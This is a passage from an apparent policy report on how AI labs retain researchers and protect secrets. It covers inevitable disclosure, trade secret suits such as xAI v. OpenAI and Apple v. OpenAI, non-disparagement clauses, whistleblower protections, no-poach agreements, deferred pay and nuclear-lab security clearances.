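It is hard to say, though, how she could comply. If a new colleague proposes the failed approach, she can warn him and perhaps disclose a secret, or stay silent and let her new employer waste money. Even her lack of enthusiasm may suggest to him that the approach fails. A judge could sensibly forbid her to hand over a table of fifty failed runs and their results. But an order never to let those failures influence her choice of experiments would nearly bar her from doing research.

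### Inevitable disclosure and the return of the noncompete

Some employers have argued that a former employee can be barred from taking a job at a rival because doing that job would necessarily use the old employer's secrets. This theory is called inevitable disclosure.

The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its pricing and marketing plans for the coming year. In November 1994 he accepted a senior job at Quaker, whose Gatorade and Snapple drinks competed with PepsiCo's. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. The trial judge still barred him from starting at Quaker until after May 1995, and a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the order. The appeals judges reasoned that Redmond would rely on PepsiCo's plans when making decisions about Gatorade and Snapple unless he could keep the two companies'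 information entirely separate in his mind. They also gave weight to the trial judge's finding that he had not been candid with PepsiCo about his new job, which made it harder to trust him to keep its secrets.

The argument applies well to frontier AI, perhaps better than to soft drinks. A researcher who has planned a lab's largest training runs can hardly plan a competitor's without drawing on what she learned. But the more convincing the argument is, the more her duty of secrecy works like a noncompete. She may lose a new job because of how much she knows, even though she only agreed to keep it secret. When she signed, she had no chance to ask for more pay in return for staying out of the market, and nobody told her how long she might have to stay out.

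A California appeals court rejected the inevitable disclosure theory in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Douglas Whyte, a sales executive at the lock maker Schlage, had handled its business with Home Depot. He left for Kwikset, a direct competitor that also sold to Home Depot. Like Redmond, he had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. The court accepted that some of what he knew could be a trade secret but refused to bar him from the job. It reasoned that inevitable disclosure creates a noncompete after the fact, which would conflict with California's ban on noncompetes.

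A confidentiality agreement can have the same effect as a noncompete if it is broad enough. Richard Brown, who worked on statistical trading strategies at TGS Management, signed one that treated almost any information usable in securities trading as confidential. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce the agreement because it would in practice have barred him from his profession for good. An AI lab that defined "all methods of training language models" as confidential would risk the same ruling.

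Congress limited inevitable disclosure in the DTSA. A judge may issue an injunction to prevent actual or threatened misappropriation, but the injunction may not "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship". The judge can attach conditions to the new job, such as keeping a researcher off a particular project, but only on evidence that she threatens to misuse secrets, not merely because of what she knows. The injunction also may not conflict with a state law that protects people's freedom to work.

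The limit applies only to claims under the federal statute. An employer in Illinois, where *PepsiCo* arose, can sue under the state's trade secrets law and still argue inevitable disclosure. In California, neither route helps an employer much without evidence that the researcher took something or plans to misuse it.

### xAI's lawsuits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

xAI had that kind of evidence against Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, whom it sued in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the complaint alleged that Li sold about $7 million of company shares and quit three days later. xAI also alleged that he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to cover his tracks. It accused him of uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account. He had by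 then accepted a job at OpenAI.

On 2 September a California judge granted xAI a temporary order requiring Li to turn over his devices and accounts. Based on evidence that Li had taken files, the order also barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession. OpenAI withdrew its offer.

The order was hard to carry out because Li was also under criminal investigation. FBI agents had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. His lawyers argued that identifying where he had stored xAI's data would help prosecutors build a case against him, and he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Judge Rita Lin ruled that he had to respond to xAI's questions but could claim this right on individual questions.

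xAI also sued OpenAI in September 2025. Eight of its employees had left for OpenAI in quick succession, and xAI alleged that OpenAI had encouraged them to bring secrets with them. Besides Li, it accused the engineer Jimmy Fraiture of copying source code to a personal device. It pointed out that both men had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter through the encrypted app Signal and had downloaded material while negotiating their offers. OpenAI (2025) denied improperly encouraging anyone to leave. It said that Fraiture had deleted any files before he joined, and that Li had never worked there at all.

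Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". The dismissed complaint described what employees had done before they joined OpenAI, but nothing OpenAI had done. Under California law, possessing a trade secret is not by itself misappropriation. Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* reports her concern that xAI's argument came "a hair's breadth away" from making possession enough.

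xAI's success against Li had also weakened its case against OpenAI. Because the temporary order and the withdrawn offer kept him from starting work, xAI could not plausibly argue that OpenAI had used whatever he took.

On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the amended complaint and did not allow another. xAI had argued that OpenAI used its interviews with Li to try to extract secrets. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin considered questions about Li's past projects a routine part of hiring. She wrote that ruling otherwise could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. The ruling did not decide xAI's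 separate claims against Li.

A lab can hire many people from one competitor and ask what they worked on. It would take a much greater risk if it asked a candidate to bring files or made a job depend on receiving them.

### Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI was facing a more difficult case, which Apple had filed in July against OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) identifies the two as Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, who had spent 24 years at Apple, and Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who joined OpenAI in January 2026. Apple said that more than 400 of its former employees worked at OpenAI. The suit concerns consumer devices rather than model training, but the same legal test applies to both.

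Apple alleged that Tan and Liu had used its secrets to help OpenAI develop hardware. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), Apple also accused them of using inside knowledge to learn more from Apple staff who came for interviews, and of teaching new hires how to avoid scrutiny when they left Apple. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reported that in August Apple said it had reason to believe at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information.

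Apple's allegations connect OpenAI to the theft more directly than xAI's do, because Apple accuses one of OpenAI's own executives and describes what happened after people joined. OpenAI denied the allegations, saying that it had no need for Apple's secrets and that Apple was presenting "ordinary job interviews" as theft to discourage staff from leaving. Lin accepted a similar argument in June, but asking candidates about past projects is very different from asking them questions based on secrets the interviewer brought from the same company.

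At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction against the use of its information. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reports that he called Apple's request to inspect every device and data store holding its secrets a "huge ask". A few hours before the hearing, OpenAI alleged that a former employee who returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts. It asked for time to investigate before deciding whether to bring counterclaims. Apple said it had found no evidence to support the allegation.

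Davila never ruled on Apple's request for an injunction because the parties reached an agreement. The defendants promised not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information, to preserve evidence, and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of devices and accounts that held such information. *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reports that devices belonging to 14 employees were to be copied. Davila approved the agreement on 16 October.

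OpenAI admitted nothing and no court has decided whether anyone took a trade secret, though some reports might leave the impression that Apple won the case. At the end of October the parties were still gathering evidence. AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported another order requiring OpenAI to give Apple details of its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices. Apple has made hiring its employees slower and more expensive for OpenAI, but it has not brought anyone back or stopped anyone from working there.

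### Proving that a model contains a secret

If its suit had continued, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used xAI's secrets. This is harder to prove for a training method than for a customer list. A company that steals a customer list soon starts calling the customers, but one that steals a training method releases a better model, as it probably would have done anyway. Even its own engineers may be unable to say how much one technique contributed to the result.

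Trade secret owners can sometimes prove indirectly that a competitor used their secrets. WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused its former chief executive and former head of hardware of copying its source code and founding a competitor, AllRide. In 2019 Davila, the judge in Apple's current case, granted WeRide an injunction. AllRide had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after one of the men left WeRide, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed this independently in that time. AllRide had also put its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put theirs elsewhere. The expert said WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position.

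Rapid progress is weaker evidence of trade secret theft in frontier AI, where every leading lab regularly releases models with new abilities. The lab's internal records would be better evidence. If a lab had spent a year testing many learning rates and then, the week a researcher arrived, adopted her former employer's unusual value without testing it, its logs would be evidence that she had shared the value. But the former employer can normally demand those logs only after a judge has allowed the suit to proceed, and xAI's suit never reached that stage.

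People who use a finished product are also less likely to be liable for trade secret theft than people who build it. In *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010), a California appeals court held that Intel, which never saw its supplier's source code, had not used the trade secrets in that code merely by running the supplier's software.

In the best-known dispute over self-driving technology, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, sued Uber in 2017. Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 of the project's files before leaving Google in January 2016 to found a company that Uber soon bought. The judge ordered Uber to keep him away from work on lidar, the laser sensors at the centre of the dispute. The companies settled during the trial in February 2018, when Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million. Waymo could point to the files, the download records and Uber's purchase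 of Levandowski's company. Few employers would have as much evidence against a researcher who took only what she remembered.

A lawsuit may discourage other staff from leaving even if the employer would eventually lose, because they will see what happens to people who do. The DTSA lets a judge order a trade secret owner that sues in bad faith to pay the defendant's legal fees. OpenAI asked for this in its answer to xAI's complaint, but Beck Reed Riden notes that such awards are rare and that several courts require both a baseless claim and an improper motive.

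### Criminal charges

Federal prosecutors can charge someone with theft of trade secrets if she knowingly takes them for another's benefit and knows that this will harm the owner. The maximum sentence for each count is 10 years in prison, or 15 years for economic espionage, which means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government or its agents.

The main AI case concerns Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who worked on the company's supercomputing systems. Starting in May 2022, he copied confidential files about the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train AI models. He pasted their contents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another.

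Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, his lawyer told the jury that the government was asking it to "speculate", because Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. The lawyer also disputed that the files were trade secrets. In January 2026 the jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts.

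xAI's suit against OpenAI failed because xAI could not connect the stolen files to anything OpenAI did. In Ding's criminal case, prosecutors had to prove what he took and what he intended, but not that any company ever trained a model with the stolen material.

Punishments vary widely. Klaus Pflugbeil was sentenced to two years in prison in 2024 for conspiring to send an electric vehicle company's secrets to others. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of theft and was sentenced to 18 months in 2020, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. The threat of prison deters wealthy people more than damages do, but it deters copying files far more than changing jobs, because prosecutors would struggle to convict a researcher who took no documents and drew only on her memory and judgment.

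### Clauses that forbid criticism

Some labs have also asked staff to agree to non-disparagement clauses, which are promises not to say negative things about the company, even true things that reveal no secrets. These clauses do little to keep training methods from competitors, but they can stop a departing researcher from explaining why she left.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Within a week OpenAI had removed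 the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. It also released former staff from their promises not to criticise it, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

A similar dispute began at Google DeepMind in autumn 2026. Two researchers resigned in October over the company's military work, which led British colleagues to check their own contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Some of these contracts forbade employees from criticizing Google indefinitely, even after they left. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an internal discussion among dozens of employees, some of whom compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee told the Washington Post that even if Google could not enforce the clause,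 "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

Google replied that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed its terms for new ones. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that staff want it removed from existing contracts as well. Their request is reasonable, since Google would lose nothing by deleting the clause if it does not intend to use it. While the clause remains, an employee has to trust that managers will not change their minds after she gives an interview they dislike. Void noncompetes keep people in their jobs in much the same way.

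### What staff may say despite a contract

Whistleblower laws override some of these promises, but they protect a report to the authorities much better than an interview with a newspaper.

Under the DTSA, nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. California's general whistleblower statute bars employers from stopping staff who reasonably believe the company has broken the law from reporting it to the government or a manager. The DTSA's protection matters in California because the state statute has an exception for trade secrets.

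Much of what worries AI researchers may be dangerous without being illegal. California partly addressed this problem with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). Under the Act, a developer of frontier models may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can report the danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company.

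The Act's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover an engineer who works on training speed and sees a dangerous test result. It also does not protect employees who go to the press. Another California law gives employees more freedom to speak in public, but about a narrower subject. Under that law, a non-disparagement clause cannot stop an employee from disclosing workplace conduct that she has reason to believe is unlawful.

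British law covers more kinds of danger. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract term is void insofar as it stops a worker or former worker from making a "protected disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a listed kind of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger need not be illegal, and it counts even if it is only likely to arise.

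A DeepMind researcher can make such a disclosure to her employer, a lawyer or an official regulator for the subject. The conditions for going to a journalist are stricter. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, she must not be acting for personal gain, and going to the press must be reasonable in the circumstances. Usually she must also have first raised the matter with Google or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The rules are somewhat looser for an exceptionally serious failure.

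If a researcher bound by Google's lifetime ban on criticism found that a model had helped testers design a dangerous pathogen and that managers had ignored her warnings, the ban probably could not stop her from speaking. Whistleblower law would probably not help her if she wanted to say that Google should not sell AI to armed forces, because that is an opinion about a lawful business. She would then have to rely on Google's assurance that it does not enforce the ban, or persuade a court that a lifetime ban is unreasonable.

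## Agreements not to hire, and pay that is lost on leaving

Employers can also try to keep researchers without restricting what they do or say after they leave. They can agree with other employers not to recruit or hire each other's staff, though these no-poach agreements are usually illegal. They can also pay people in shares and bonuses that they lose if they leave, which is usually legal. Silicon Valley companies tried no-poach agreements in the 2000s, and AI labs now rely mainly on pay.

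### Why a bare promise not to hire is illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Judges usually weigh an agreement's benefits against the harm it does to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, are illegal "per se", whatever their effects.

Employers compete for workers much as shops compete for customers, so two employers that agree not to hire each other's staff are dividing up a market. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and Worker Welfare*, calls such agreements employer cartels and argues that courts should treat them like cartels of sellers. The employers need not sell similar products. His example is eBay and Intuit, which hardly compete for customers but both hire software engineers.

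No-poach agreements are harder for a researcher to notice than noncompetes, because employers make them with each other and don't ask her to sign. She may never learn why a rival did not try to recruit her.

A no-poach promise can be lawful if it is "ancillary", meaning that it is part of a genuine collaboration and reasonably necessary to it. Judges then apply the rule of reason. In *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), both companies supplied travelling nurses to hospitals. Aya filled jobs that AMN could not, and had promised not to solicit AMN's staff. A federal appeals court upheld the promise because, without it, AMN could hardly share its business with a competitor that might use the arrangement to recruit its staff.

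### Apple, Google and the engineers they did not call

The best-known no-poach agreements covered engineers in California, where noncompetes are void. Fortune (2015) linked the agreements to that rule, since companies there had to find other ways to stop staff from leaving.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2010) describes five agreements among six companies. Apple made one with Adobe by May 2005, one with Google by 2006 and one with Pixar by April 2007. Google made two more in 2007, with Intel and Intuit. The companies promised not to "cold call" each other's employees, meaning approach people who had not applied for a job, though the agreement between Google and Intuit bound only Google. The agreements covered all employees regardless of job or location and had no end date, and the companies did not tell their staff about them.

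Much of the evidence came out later, when employees sued. Koh (2014), in *In re: High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*, found substantial evidence that Apple's Steve Jobs was a central figure. After Google tried to recruit from the team behind Apple's web browser, he told Google's co-founder Sergey Brin that "if you hire a single one of these people that means war". In 2007 Google dismissed a recruiter within the hour because Jobs had complained that the recruiter had approached an Apple engineer. In practice the understanding went further than cold calls, since Google also abandoned a planned engineering centre in Paris after Jobs objected to its hiring four Apple engineers, three of whom had already left the company.

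Some companies refused to take part. Edward Colligan, who ran the phone maker Palm, told Jobs that his proposal was wrong and probably illegal, and Jobs answered by pointing to Apple's patents. Facebook turned down a truce with Google in 2008 and kept recruiting Google's engineers. In 2010 Google raised the base pay of all its salaried staff by 10% and gave every employee $1,000. This was useful evidence for the employees because it suggested that one company's recruiting could raise pay even for people no recruiter had called. Pixar's president similarly testified that soliciting staff "messes up the pay structure".

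The Justice Department sued the six companies on 24 September 2010 and announced a settlement the same day. The companies paid no fine but promised that they would not make such agreements during the next five years.

The employees' class action cost the companies more. It covered technical staff at the six companies and at Lucasfilm, which had a similar agreement with Pixar. The employees' expert estimated that they had lost more than $3 billion in wages, and a court would have had to triple any damages a jury awarded. Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar settled for $20 million. A month before trial, the other four agreed to pay $324.5 million, but Judge Lucy Koh rejected the deal. The three companies that settled first accounted for only 5% of the class's wages, so at the same rate the other four would have owed at least $380 million.

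The companies raised their offer to $415 million, which Koh (2015) approved. The 64,466 class members would receive about $5,770 each on average. The settlements came to about 14% of the lost wages estimated by the employees' expert. The companies disputed that estimate, but even if it was three times too high, the agreements saved them more than they paid in settlements.

### Enforcement since 2025

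American employers now risk prison as well as damages for no-poach agreements. Under the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025), prosecutors may bring felony charges against companies and individuals even if the agreement was unwritten and never carried out. The Biden administration issued the guidelines in its last days, over the dissent of the FTC's two Republicans. The law firm WSGR wrote in January 2026 that the agencies had not withdrawn the guidelines, but it advised companies to watch what enforcers do instead.

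The FTC has continued to bring civil cases. In February 2026 it finalised an order that stops Adamas, a building services contractor, from enforcing no-hire agreements with its customers. According to Ogletree, this was the agency's third such action. McDermott's *The FTC’s strategy on noncompetes in 2026* notes that no-poach agreements are in the agency's plan for 2026 to 2030.

Criminal prosecutions have been less successful. A jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita in 2022. The next year a judge acquitted managers accused of restricting the hiring of aerospace engineers, because their agreement had so many exceptions that it did not really divide the market. The Justice Department won its first jury verdict in a labour case in April 2025, against Eduardo Lopez, an executive who was sentenced to 40 months in prison. But Lopez had fixed nurses' wages, so the verdict is weak evidence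 of how a jury would treat an agreement not to hire.

In June 2025, the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a total of €329 million, its first fines for a labour market cartel. The companies had agreed not to poach each other's employees, exchanged sensitive information and divided up countries between them. Delivery Hero owned a minority stake in Glovo at the time, and its investment agreement contained promises not to hire certain staff, which the companies soon extended to all staff. The case is relevant to AI companies because Google owns part of Anthropic and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and these investors might want similar promises.

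French regulators make much the same distinction as American ones. WSGR reports that they fined engineering and IT companies €29.5 million for two general no-poach agreements, but closed their investigation of non-solicitation clauses in partnership contracts between some of the same firms. Advocate General Emiliou, an adviser to the EU's highest court, was more lenient. In a non-binding opinion, he thought the financial emergency of the pandemic might justify a no-poach agreement between Portuguese football clubs.

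Britain's Competition and Markets Authority treats no-poach agreements as a form of cartel, for which it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Its first fine in a labour-market case, £4.2 million in March 2025, was for sports broadcasters' collusion over freelancers' pay, not for a no-poach agreement. Sky escaped a fine by reporting the collusion.

### Pay that depends on staying

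An employer can also make leaving expensive on its own, by granting a researcher shares that "vest", or become hers, in instalments, commonly over four years. If she resigns after two years, she keeps what has vested and loses the rest. At many companies, nothing vests during an initial period called a "cliff", which is traditionally a year.

A retention bonus works the same way but is usually paid in cash, and the employee receives it only if she still works there on a set date. A signing bonus is paid at the start, so the employer has to ask for it back if she leaves early. The harshest version is forfeiture for competition, in which she loses pay for joining a rival, sometimes including pay she would have kept if she had retired or become a teacher.

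Labs have used these tools heavily, but competition for staff has weakened them. In August 2025 OpenAI reportedly promised about 1,000 researchers and engineers special bonuses, paid in instalments over two years and worth millions of dollars for some. But it also shortened its vesting cliff from a year to six months in 2025 and then abolished it in December, according to the Wall Street Journal. A cliff helps keep existing staff, but it puts off recruits who fear leaving with no equity if the job goes badly.

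Vested shares can also tie people to a private company, because the shares are hard to sell until the company arranges a sale. OpenAI used to let current employees sell more than former employees, but dropped the distinction in 2024 after staff objected.

### What it costs to buy someone out

Suppose a lab grants a researcher $20 million in shares, vesting evenly over four years. Eighteen months later the share price has doubled, so the unvested part is worth $25 million. A rival offers her a new four-year grant worth $60 million and a $5 million signing bonus. She can compare what she would receive by staying or leaving over the 30 months left on her old grant, ignoring salary, tax and later changes in share prices.

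| Over the next 30 months | She stays | She joins the rival now | She joins after a year's unpaid noncompete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares that vest | $25 million | $37.5 million | $22.5 million |
| Signing bonus | None | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total | $25 million | $42.5 million | $27.5 million |

She gives up $25 million by leaving and still comes out $17.5 million ahead. Staying would pay as well only if her old lab's shares rose by another 70% while the rival's stayed flat. A one-year noncompete would reduce her gain to $2.5 million, which she might not think worth a year out of the field. Deferred pay therefore retains people much better where noncompetes are enforceable than in California, where a rival only has to offer more money.

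Meta offered some very large pay packages in 2025. The New York Times reported that it offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $125 million over four years, and roughly doubled the offer when he declined. He accepted the second offer. The Wall Street Journal reported an offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, that might have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed the description. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta a few months later. Reported totals like these are usually calculated as if the recruit will stay for the whole period and the shares will do well, so they overstate what anyone has been promised in cash.

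Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that he would not match such offers person by person, because it would be unfair to colleagues at the same level. Apple and Google had the same worry twenty years earlier, but Amodei accepted that some people might leave.

Money does not reliably keep people either. Noam Shazeer left Google less than two years after its costly deal to bring him back.

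### A reward for staying or a penalty for leaving

Losing $25 million affects a researcher the same way whatever her contract calls the loss, but courts consider whether she had already earned the money and why she lost it.

In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), a stockbroker had chosen to take part of his pay in shares that vested after two years, then resigned before they did. California's Supreme Court held that he had not earned them, because he had agreed to receive them only if he stayed. But in *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), the same court held that a company could not stop a retired employee's pension on the ground that he had gone to work for a competitor. A California lab can therefore cancel the unvested shares of everyone who resigns, but it probably cannot cancel only those of people who join rivals. Washington State's new law will also treat forfeiture for joining a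 rival as a noncompete.

Delaware, where many AI companies are incorporated, takes nearly the opposite view. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), a financial firm had withheld millions of dollars from former partners who joined competitors. The state's Supreme Court enforced the forfeiture without asking whether it was reasonable, reasoning that the partners had been free to compete and had chosen to do so and forfeit the money. Later that year, in *LKQ v. Rutledge*, it applied the same principle to an ordinary manager's shares.

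Californians can usually avoid a contract term that applies another state's law, but California's labour code makes an exception for employees whose own lawyers negotiated the term. A researcher who can afford a good lawyer may therefore be easier to bind to Delaware's rule than a junior colleague who signed the standard form. It is unclear whether the exception survives California's newer laws against noncompetes.

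Since January 2026, California has also restricted new contracts that make people repay money when they leave. An employer can still reclaim a signing bonus, but only if the repayment period is no longer than two years, the amount owed falls over time, and the employee was allowed to choose instead to receive the bonus at the end of the period, with no risk of having to return it. The employer cannot demand repayment from someone it lays off.

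English courts tend to allow employers to reward staff for staying. In *Steel v Spencer Road* (2023), a recruiter had to repay a bonus because he resigned within three months of receiving it. The High Court held that the clause was not a restraint of trade merely because it discouraged him from leaving. A clause that took the bonus back only if he joined a competitor would be easier to challenge.

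### Hiring and pay at a joint project

If several governments set up a joint project with the help of existing labs, they might ask the labs to promise not to hire the project's staff. This would be a no-poach agreement. Unless a law exempted it, the labs could be liable even if the project itself were immune as an arm of government.

The 2010 settlement is a rough guide to what might be lawful. It let the six companies make non-solicitation promises as part of a real collaboration, provided that the parties signed a written contract that identified the collaboration, covered only employees who would work directly on it, specified who those employees were and set an end date. The labs could perhaps promise not to approach two hundred named researchers until a year after the project ends, though those researchers could still apply to the labs on their own initiative.

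A joint project to slow AI development would be harder to defend in an American court, because the exception for ancillary promises protects collaborations that help competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and left that question to Congress. Labs that agreed to slow down for safety, and not to hire each other's staff in the meantime, would be relying on a similar argument.

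Official guidance is currently scarce. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, as DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) recounts. In February 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a replacement, including on "labor collaborations". The agencies were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics warned them that companies abandon useful joint work, such as AI safety testing, when they cannot tell whether it is legal.

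Governments could remove the uncertainty by granting an exemption. The US Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they join a voluntary agreement approved for national defence. British ministers can exclude an agreement from competition law to avoid a conflict with the country's international obligations, which would suit a project founded by treaty. An American exemption would also have to override state law, since California's attorney general has used the state's noncompete statute against no-poach agreements. Winning political support for an exemption may be harder than drafting it. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's hostile response.

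Even a lawful promise not to hire would bind only the labs that made it. Facebook refused to make one in 2008, which forced Google to raise pay, and one well-funded lab outside the project could force the project's managers to do the same.

A public body would have little to offer in response, because it has no shares to grant and the main US civil service pay scale went up to only $195,200 in 2025. The researcher in the example above gives up about fifty times that, $10 million a year in shares, by leaving her lab. The labs could not help by agreeing to cap their own salaries, because that would be wage-fixing, the crime for which Lopez went to prison. A participating lab could let her shares continue to vest while she worked at the project. She would then keep her shares, but she would own a growing stake in a company that might profit from what she learned at the project.

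## Security clearances and secrecy law in national laboratories

A government project could not match a frontier lab's pay, but governments can decide who learns a secret and can imprison people who reveal it. The United States has used both powers since the 1940s at its national laboratories, government-owned research centres that include the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Anyone who works on weapons there needs a security clearance. Clearance holders can resign and join a university or an AI company, but their duty of secrecy lasts for life.

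### Access ends with the job

Officials grant a clearance only to people they judge "reliable and trustworthy enough to protect classified information", according to *What to Expect When Being Processed* (2022), a Department of Energy guide for applicants at the laboratories the department owns. Cleared people may still see only the classified information their work requires, a rule known as "need to know".

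When a researcher leaves, she loses her access. At Sandia, according to the laboratory's *DOE Clearance Topics of Interest*, her manager goes through a termination statement with her, which reminds her of her continuing duties, and sends the signed copy to the clearance office within three working days. If nobody can reach her, the manager notes that she was unavailable and the clearance ends anyway. Ending a clearance this way is routine and generally does not stop her from applying for another later.

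| | While she works at the laboratory | After she resigns |
|---|---|---|
| Access to classified information | Whatever her work requires | None, unless she takes another cleared job |
| Background checks | Continue | Stop |
| Duty of secrecy | Applies | Applies for life |
| Official review of her writing | Before she releases anything that may contain secrets | The same |
| Choice of employer | She already has one | Mostly free, though some rules cover work for foreign states |

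### Restricted Data and the Q clearance

Most American secrets are secret because an official, acting under a presidential order, decided to classify them. Lawyers call nuclear secrets "born secret" because the law restricts them without any such decision. Congress created this category, called Restricted Data, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it in the 1954 Act, which is still in force. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified.

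The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) requires officials to treat new information that fits the definition as classified until the Energy Department's director of classification makes an initial decision. The director considers whether experts already know the information, whether it would help another country or terrorists build a weapon, and how the public would benefit from its release. The director must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Officials also must not use classification to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

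The Department of Energy has two main clearances, Q and L. Q corresponds to Top Secret elsewhere in the government and L to Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Clearance Processing Times Head in the Right Direction* (2022). ClearanceJobs' *The FOIA Process Demystified* (2023) traces the letter Q to the Personnel Security Questionnaire that the Manhattan Project used to vet its staff.

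An applicant, who must be a US citizen, completes a long questionnaire about her life. Investigators check records and, depending on the level of clearance, may interview her, her friends and her neighbours. The Department of Energy then decides whether to grant the clearance. At Sandia, Q and L clearances both require a new investigation every five years. The government also monitors cleared staff between investigations. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes an FBI service called Rap Back, which alerts an agency when the police arrest someone it has cleared.

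### Secrecy for life

Before a weapons designer sees anything classified, she signs a nondisclosure agreement that binds her until the government releases her in writing. Under the agreement, she gives up any money she might earn from an unauthorised disclosure. Her duty of secrecy is stricter than under a private confidentiality agreement, which normally exempts information that has become public. A leak does not automatically declassify Restricted Data. People with access must not confirm or correct what they read about it in the press, so she may be unable to discuss an article that others can discuss freely.

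People with access to Restricted Data must also submit for review any document that might contain such data before they release it. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reviews its former officers' writing about intelligence whether or not it seems to contain secrets.

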